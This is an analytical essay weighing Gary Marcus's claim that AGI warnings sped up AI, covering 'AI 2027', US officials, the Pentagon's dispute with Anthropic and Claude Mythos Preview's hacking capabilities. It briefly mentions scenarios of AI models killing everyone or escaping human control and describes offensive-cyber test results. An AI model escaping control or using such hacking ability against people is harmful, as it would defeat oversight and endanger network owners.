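Marcus had criticised the scenario since it came out, calling it fiction, not science. His most serious charge was that texts like it are "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", which want people to think AGI is imminent so they can raise huge sums. He argued that outsiders who tell the story well distract people from the flaws in the companies' own version.

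Kokotajlo is unlikely to have meant to promote OpenAI. He left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) But his sincerity, like the sincerity that Alexander defends in his October 2026 essay, doesn't refute the charge that such warnings sped up AI, because an investor can believe the part of "AI 2027" in which OpenBrain builds powerful models and dismiss the part in which those models kill everyone.

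To support his claim, Marcus would have to find investors who invested because of such warnings. The largest deal of spring 2025 doesn't help him, because OpenAI announced on 31 March that it was raising $40 billion, three days before "AI 2027" came out. The scenario could have made later investors keener, but by then they could also see that OpenAI's sales were growing fast.

### What Vance said before and after

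Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read "AI 2027", but he had set out his view of AI two months before it came out. On 11 February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suspected that companies asking for rules were trying to hold back their competitors. "AI 2027" can't have caused these views. Aschenbrenner's essays could have, but they are an unlikely source for Vance's contempt for safety worries, because Aschenbrenner was so worried about losing control of superintelligence.

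In May, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

Vance was describing the dilemma that OpenBrain's committee faces, and like the committee in the ending where everyone dies, he gave China's closeness in the race as a reason to continue. Marcus could fairly cite this as a warning that failed to persuade its most important reader. It is weaker evidence that the warning made Vance want to go faster. He already wanted speed in February, and Senator Blumenthal had raised the same objection to a pause in 2023. If anything, Vance's "I don't know" was slightly more cautious than what he had said in Paris.

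### Older reasons to race China

American officials were competing with China over AI well before either text appeared. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player, which Chinese commentators treated as a "Sputnik moment", according to the commission's chapter. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Doomers may have some indirect responsibility for AlphaGo's win, since Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find its first large investor, but China was reacting to the win itself rather than to any warning.

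The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Americans much more in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that could reason about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available one. DeepSeek claimed to have trained the underlying model very cheaply. On 27 January, as investors reacted, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. Vance spoke in Paris two weeks later. Kuiken was still using DeepSeek as a lesson in May, when he said he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

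AI companies had commercial reasons to encourage this fear. A week before the commission called for its Manhattan Project, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the country faced a "compute gap". Obsolete compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles, although it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect it from state AI laws and to let it train models on copyrighted material, citing competition with China as a reason for both.

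Altman had also joined Trump at the White House on 21 January, the day after the inauguration, to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Trump therefore didn't need warnings about AGI to convince him that AI was important. The race framing would very probably have taken hold in 2025 without either forecast, although Aschenbrenner may have helped to attach it to AGI specifically.

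### Officials who wanted speed but not AGI

Marcus wrote in late 2025 that the country had built its entire national policy on the idea that AGI was about to arrive. If so, the people who made the policy should have believed it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, presented the administration's AI plan with two colleagues on 23 July 2025. The plan, "Winning the Race", called for less regulation and faster permits for data centres. Less than three weeks later, Sacks wrote online that the doomers had been wrong to predict a rapid take-off to AGI, because the leading models were converging on similar levels of performance and none was pulling ahead.

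So Sacks wanted America to move quickly on AI but didn't think superintelligence was imminent. He mainly described winning as market share, with most of the world running on American chips and models, which is a goal a country can have for any valuable industry. He had also accused a "doomer industrial complex" of using fear to get favourable regulation. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that August that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. Marcus presents Krishnan as angry at having been misled when Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast dates in November, but by then Krishnan had been rejecting such forecasts for months.

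Marcus also says the White House was taking its cues from podcasts that were enthusiastic about "AI 2027", including *All-In*. Sacks, a co-host of *All-In*, had been attacking doomers.

President Biden's officials fit Marcus's account better. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said in March 2025 that he expected something like AGI to arrive, quite possibly during Trump's term. In January, just before leaving office, Biden had ordered federal agencies to lease land to companies for large AI data centres. These officials took short timelines seriously and helped the industry to build, but they also required companies to report safety tests and tightened the limits on chip exports, so their belief pushed them towards caution as well as speed. If the forecasts sped up AI through this administration, they did so by making some data centres easier to build, which Trump's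 officials would probably have done anyway.

Chip exports are the clearest sign that Trump's officials didn't share the forecasters' view. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and anyone who agreed with him would try hard to keep advanced chips away from China. Sacks argued for selling China more of these chips, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to export there before. The administration began to take warnings about AI more seriously only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built a model alarmingly good at hacking.

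## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Marcus's main example of warnings backfiring began as a contract dispute. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a danger to national security after the company refused to let the military use Claude without limits. Three days later Casey Mock published "Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal", the essay that prompted Marcus to write his own.

New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) includes extracts in which Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who sees a Happy Meal advertisement in every commercial break and then rides past a McDonald's. In the comparison, the advertisers are the Rationalists and effective altruists, who spent years insisting that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Mock thinks politicians and journalists largely accepted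 this, and so gave up the case for regulating AI like any other technology. In Mock's view, the doomers imagined officials who would respond sensibly to careful arguments, and did not consider what an impulsive official would do with a technology they had called the hinge of history.

The analogy works only if Hegseth saw the advertisements and they made him want something he wouldn't have wanted otherwise. Mock also writes that something like this would have happened under any administration, which makes Hegseth's impulsiveness less important than the analogy suggests.

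### From the contract to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

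In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording. On 9 January Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI.

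The Pentagon became more suspicious because of a military raid on 3 January, in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. News reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

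Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised any and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree, as Hendrix (2026) records in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work as a security danger, or invoke the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government make companies supply what it needs for national defence, so he could have used it to demand Claude without the limits.

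Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He also gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026).

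The break was incomplete. *The Washington Post* reported on 4 March that the military was using Claude in its war against Iran. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban, and told the company "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and designations under each are challenged in a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, and they have had opposite results.

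| Law | Court | Spring 2026 | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal district court, San Francisco | 26 March: designation blocked for the time being | 27 August: designation struck down |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court, Washington | 8 April: designation left in force | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

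In her March injunction, Lin wrote that the government's actions appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", or punishment for Anthropic's speech. She also found that the law at issue in the San Francisco case was meant to address sabotage by adversaries, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Washington judges were more cautious in April. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the passage.

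Lin's final ruling in August also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A week later Michael announced online that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right, because the ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law.

The Washington court upheld that designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law covers any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying she didn't think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

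On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do on them, but it can't stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

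### Whether talk of AGI shaped the demand

The Pentagon demanded Claude without limits in autumn 2025, and in February 2026 it punished Anthropic for refusing. Both actions need explaining. Mock's analogy, in which a child who has watched the advertisements wants the toy, is mainly about the demand. Marcus's question about why Hegseth was "so aggressive" is more about the punishment.

Officials explained their actions in terms of authority and ideology. The new clause in Hegseth's January strategy appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and in February he refused to be held hostage by the "ideological whims of Big Tech". Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fought. He also wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it",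 which suggests he did not think the technology would decide the course of history, though people also say this about things they have just failed to get.

Michael set out the formal case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum, and none of his complaints depends on AGI being near. His main complaints were that the company had refused the clause, could change Claude's guardrails and had questioned the operation abroad. He also objected to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

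In September, reporters asked Michael about Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He dismissed it as "fear of data centers, fear of change", according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). He also said the Pentagon needed to use software "in an unconstrained way". His dismissal counts against Mock, because the official who negotiated the terms doesn't seem to have believed the advertisements. But Michael could have rejected the part about extinction and still absorbed the idea that AI would decide wars. Officials also seldom know where they picked up such a general belief, and would have little reason to credit doomers in a legal memorandum.

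The record that the administration gave to Lin includes one warning about AI, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI that Amodei published in January. In it he called for a hard line against democracies abusing such AI and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If the essay influenced officials, it probably annoyed them, and Anthropic lost a customer. Marcus describes nearly the opposite, in which a warning makes officials want the product more.

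Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to run lethal weapons without a human, and that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also didn't base his case on Claude being close to AGI. Marcus agrees about the weapons, writing in March that they lacked the necessary reliability. By the summer the government's lawyers were making a related argument, that AI models were so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon couldn't inspect them as it would hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Lawyers choose arguments that might win, so this doesn't show what Hegseth believed in February. But the government was asking a court to let it distrust an LLM, and officials taken in by hype would be expected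 to trust LLMs too much.

### Control over a supplier

A simpler explanation for the demand is that the military didn't want a supplier deciding how it could use AI. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, the Pentagon was fighting for the right to make the decision itself. Even if it also wanted those uses, it didn't need to believe in AGI to want them.

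The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A general might have the same concern about any weapon whose manufacturer could object to how it was used.

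Anthropic had less control than the word "veto" suggests. Its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract, and it could neither monitor that use nor switch Claude off. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

The Pentagon had faced this problem before ChatGPT. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Any defence secretary who remembered that had a reason to want firmer terms, even if he knew nothing of Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI.

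OpenAI's deal complicates the explanation that the Pentagon wanted control. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten noted that Altman had announced an agreement excluding the same two uses, and asked whether the dispute had been pointless. Marcus calls OpenAI's contract "weak" and "loophole-laden". If he is right about the loopholes, the Pentagon got the final decision it wanted from OpenAI. But if OpenAI's limits were as firm as Anthropic's, a wish for control can't explain why Hegseth accepted OpenAI's limits and banned Anthropic.

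### Punishment for criticism

A wish for control also can't explain why the government went so far. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought AI from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Instead, Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government. She pointed out that they hadn't acted as if they feared sabotage. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential. The Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in sensitive work.

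The majority in Washington disagreed, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin's position seems stronger, at least about the broadest measures. The Pentagon could reasonably change suppliers over a refused term, but that is a poor reason to stop a company that makes tanks from using Claude in its payroll department. Which court is right hardly matters to Marcus's argument, because officials who were angry about a refusal or about criticism could have done all this without thinking that AGI was close.

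### A product that already worked

The Pentagon could have left, but it kept negotiating for months because Claude was useful. Anthropic told Lin that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the government didn't dispute this. Hegseth had praised Claude to Amodei in person, and the military had used it in a war.

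The threat to use the Defense Production Act also makes most sense if Hegseth thought Claude was valuable. The threat is the best evidence for Marcus's claim that the administration considered LLMs critical to the nation's survival, but it isn't very strong evidence. The government used the same law to get ventilators in 2020 and baby formula in 2022, so officials can call a product essential without believing it will decide the future of humanity.

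Marcus can reply that a tool can be useful for sorting intelligence reports and still be far too unreliable to choose targets, and that officials who had heard years of hype might not notice the difference. But Hegseth didn't need the hype to want the tool. He had two years of results from his own department, and satisfaction with those results is a more ordinary explanation for his interest than hype.

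The evidence suggests that Hegseth would very probably have made the same demand even if nobody had forecast AGI. The forecasts may have made officials somewhat more eager, as Marcus allows with "perhaps in part", but so far no document or witness has linked the forecasts to the demand.

People who feared AI did help cause the dispute in another way. Some of them had founded and financed Anthropic, which told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Their influence appears much more clearly in Anthropic's refusal than in the Pentagon's demand. Without them, the Pentagon might have bought an LLM from a company that never objected, and the dispute Mock wrote about would not have happened.

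### Whether governments took AI "by force"

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without limits, but he carried out his other threat instead and banned the company. So this was not a case of governments taking AI "by force," in Marcus's phrase. The military already had Claude under contract and kept using it for some months while it moved to other suppliers. Anthropic had offered to help with that move.

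Later in the essay, Marcus writes that the government had begun "to try to seize the tech", which is closer to the truth. The ultimatum was coercive, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the government was using its power as a customer and regulator to punish a seller that wouldn't agree to its terms. Anthropic still owned Claude afterward, and the Pentagon was removing Claude rather than taking it over.

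### Contracts moved, but AI didn't speed up

MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that by June the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on its classified networks with little disruption. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work and expected to finish by the end of the month. It had also begun using versions of leading models adapted for military work, according to the same article.

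The dispute probably had almost no net effect on the pace of AI. It changed who supplied the Pentagon, but it gave no company much more money for research. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, which is 0.5% of the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise in a single round in spring 2025. Adapting a finished model for military use also doesn't make the next one more capable. If Anthropic did lose billions in sales, the dispute may have slowed one of the leading companies slightly, but its rivals presumably won some of those customers.

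The dispute may have had more effect on how governments use AI than on how fast AI improves. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. A company that sees this may decide not to set limits at all, which could leave military use less restricted. That would support Marcus's fear about unreliable systems in war, but not his claim that warnings of imminent AGI sped up AI.

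### How Landau-Taylor's prediction did

Landau-Taylor's prediction that the military would take over AI was right about the government's attitude. By February 2026 the Pentagon was demanding AI for any lawful use and treating a supplier's safety limits as a threat. A prediction that defence officials would respond to warnings about AI by insisting on caution would have been much less accurate.

But the takeover itself hadn't happened by December 2026. OpenAI and Google still employed their own researchers and developed the models that the Pentagon used. When Anthropic refused to cooperate, Hegseth bought from its competitors, as he might have done with any other product, rather than taking over its laboratories or building a rival to Claude.

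There is also no good evidence that campaigners produced the attitude, as Landau-Taylor expected they would, since the officials in this dispute talked mostly about who was in charge.

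## Claude Mythos Preview and the flow of money to AI companies

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to sell to the general public. Seven weeks later, investors valued the company at $965 billion, about two and a half times its February valuation. Marcus says every such alarm brings in more venture capital, and he saw the same pattern here.

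This warning was about hacking rather than extinction, and it came from a company describing its own product. It got enormous publicity when the company was about to raise money. If alarm attracts investors, as Marcus claims, the effect should be easy to see in this case. Anthropic also published its sales figures during this period, so we can compare Marcus's explanation with a more ordinary one, that the sales attracted investors.

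### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

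Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and feared that some would be less careful about who used them. To give defenders a head start, it offered Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. It also said it eventually hoped to sell models of this class widely, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

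The independent developer Simon Willison found the restriction reasonable in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A cynic could reply that giving fifty of the world's most important technology users a free trial of an exclusive product is also a good way to sell it.

### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute described two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten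 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Nobody defended the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial site.

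Marcus thought the announcement was exaggerated. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had switched off a standard protection in one of its demonstrations, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. The computer scientist Cal Newport agreed, pointing out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws, and that the score on a well-known security benchmark had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he called solid incremental progress.

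Newport's strongest evidence was an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all found one of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. But one of his readers found in the original report that the experimenters had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Finding the right few lines among millions takes most of the effort, so the experiment doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

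Whether the improvement was incremental depends on how one measures it. The score rose only from 66.6% to 83.1%, but that means the model failed about half as often. A model that completes 22 of 32 attack steps on average, and sometimes all of them, also poses a different problem from one that averages 16 and never finishes.

Later results mostly supported Anthropic. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it cut that to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's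 GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June.

### Criti-hype

Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the word to talk of AI doom. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its makers promise, gives a clear example of how such criticism can help advertise a product.

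In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd. Many scientists doubt that software can read emotions from faces. If lawmakers believed Merkley, they might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. Its makers could also cite a senator who thought it worked.

The example depends on the product not working as promised. Criti-hype requires an inflated promise for the critic to repeat, so the charge fits well with Marcus's view of LLMs. It fits Mythos Preview badly because that warning concerns a real ability. A company may still profit from such a warning, but companies also profit from describing good products accurately, so profit alone doesn't make the warning hype.

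### The charge that the warnings are marketing

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways talk of extinction might help AI companies. Such talk could make their products sound powerful, give their executives influence over regulation and divert attention from awkward questions about copyright. It could also encourage investment by supporting the belief that AI will be extremely powerful. *Against credulous AI hype* applies a similar suspicion to Mythos, arguing that readers should treat a company's documents about a new model as advertising to customers and investors.

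Newport made the accusation a moral one in June. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes at length from his article in *The New York Times*, in which he called the practice "doom trolling". He was criticizing a new Anthropic report on the possibility that AI would soon design its own successors and that humans might lose control of it. Anthropic said that slowing down would be good if possible, but that it couldn't do so while less cautious developers went ahead. Newport replied that if the company believed its own warnings, it should stop building AI and lobby for others to stop, and that otherwise it was frightening millions of people for money. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it.

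Newport leaves out the possibility that the company believes the warning and also believes that somebody worse will build the technology if it stops. Altman made this argument to Musk in 2015. The belief is convenient for a company, and Newport is right to be suspicious of it, but the company may still hold it sincerely. Newport's comparison with Ford also works better against the June report than against the April warning. In April, Anthropic kept the product off general sale and helped other people prepare, which is roughly what he would want from a car maker that had found a dangerous fault.

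Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that two months after holding Mythos back from sale, Anthropic added some guardrails and began selling it to anyone who could pay. He called this routine "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when several people who later joined Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and the episode has made it easier to laugh at later warnings.

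The two releases look alike, but a company that was honestly worried would also hold a model back, look for misuse or build safeguards, and then release it. Anthropic had announced in April that it intended to do this. Checking whether the danger was real is a better way to tell honest caution from marketing. OpenAI was guessing about what people might do with GPT-2, while in the case of Mythos Preview, programmers had already received reports of the flaws and repaired some of them.

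### Whether alarm is good for business

At the end of 2024 a journalist compared what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about the dangers of AI and found that most of them played those dangers down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought people had overhyped the idea of an AI overlord, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called such fears "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. Of these leaders, only Musk had said plainly that AI might end humanity. If talk of extinction helped to sell technology, their companies should have been among those talking about it most.

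Altman's warnings softened as his company grew. In 2015, before he had a product to sell, he wrote of a threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023, with ChatGPT a huge success, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

This is good evidence against a conspiracy of large technology companies. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because a small company can gain from a reputation that would embarrass Microsoft. Anthropic sold itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, which may have helped it attract cautious customers and certainly helped it attract its early investors, many of whom feared AI.

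But Anthropic also became quieter about the danger when it addressed investors directly. On 26 October 2026, it filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, found that the company mentioned that risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot", though the filing has 94 pages of risks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Lawyers write these documents cautiously, and Anthropic may have seen no need to repeat warnings that investors had been hearing from Amodei for years. Even so, the prospectus was an obvious place to stress the danger if the company thought fear sold shares.

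Mowshowitz's reading also partly supports Marcus. Mowshowitz says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors therefore did hear that AI would soon be extraordinarily powerful, but mainly as a promise from Anthropic itself.

Some of Anthropic's sympathisers thought the warnings were bad for business. In August remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei denied that he and other AI leaders had caused the public's dislike of AI by talking about its risks. He also rejected advice to run a glitzy, positive marketing campaign instead. People would be unlikely to give that advice if they thought the warnings were winning over the public. However, Marcus accused investors of responding to alarm, and they may react differently from the public.

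### Warnings, funding and sales

Anthropic often publishes its "run-rate revenue", which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Willison (2026) collected the figures for the first half of 2026. The table lists them alongside funding rounds and some of the best-known warnings. The November figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | Event | Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate |
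|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI announces a $40 billion round, at a valuation of $300 billion | |
| 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish "AI 2027" | |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion, at $183 billion | More than $5 billion |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI | About $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion, at $380 billion | $14 billion |
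| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic warns about Mythos Preview | More than $30 billion |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion, at $965 billion | More than $47 billion |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic sets terms for its listing, at up to $1.02 trillion | About $68 billion |

Marcus describes the sequence accurately. Amodei's essay came out a few weeks before one large funding round, and the Mythos warning came out seven weeks before another. In March 2025 investors had valued Anthropic at only $61.5 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. The May round raised its valuation above OpenAI's, then $852 billion, as Liyanage (2026) noted in *Anthropic Raises $65B at $965B Value*.

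The sequence can't show that the warnings brought in the money, because the same thing could have caused both. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at writing and understanding code. Businesses pay for that coding skill, but it also frightens people who run computer networks. A company that builds a model that is much better at coding will therefore have something new to sell and to warn about at about the same time. Warnings have also become so common that almost any funding round will follow one within a month or two.

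Sales figures partly solve this problem. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and 6 April, the day before the warning, so the warning can't have caused that growth. Revenue rose from $14 billion on 12 February to $30 billion on 6 April. At the same percentage rate of growth, it would have passed $47 billion in about the first week of May, and it did pass that figure in May. So there is no sign that the publicity made sales grow faster, though Anthropic may have had too little computing power to turn new demand into revenue.

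Investors paid less for the same sales after the warning, although it could have impressed them enough to pay more. Anthropic's valuation was about 37 times its annual revenue in September 2025, 27 times in February 2026, and 21 times in May, after the warning. Between the February and May funding rounds, the valuation rose by a factor of 2.5, while revenue rose by a factor of 3.4.

The warning may still have raised Anthropic's valuation. Investors usually pay less for each dollar of sales as a company gets bigger, and without the warning they might have paid 18 times revenue instead of 21. On $47 billion of revenue, that difference would be worth about $140 billion. But the figures can be explained without the warning, since revenue alone would have justified a higher price than Anthropic got.

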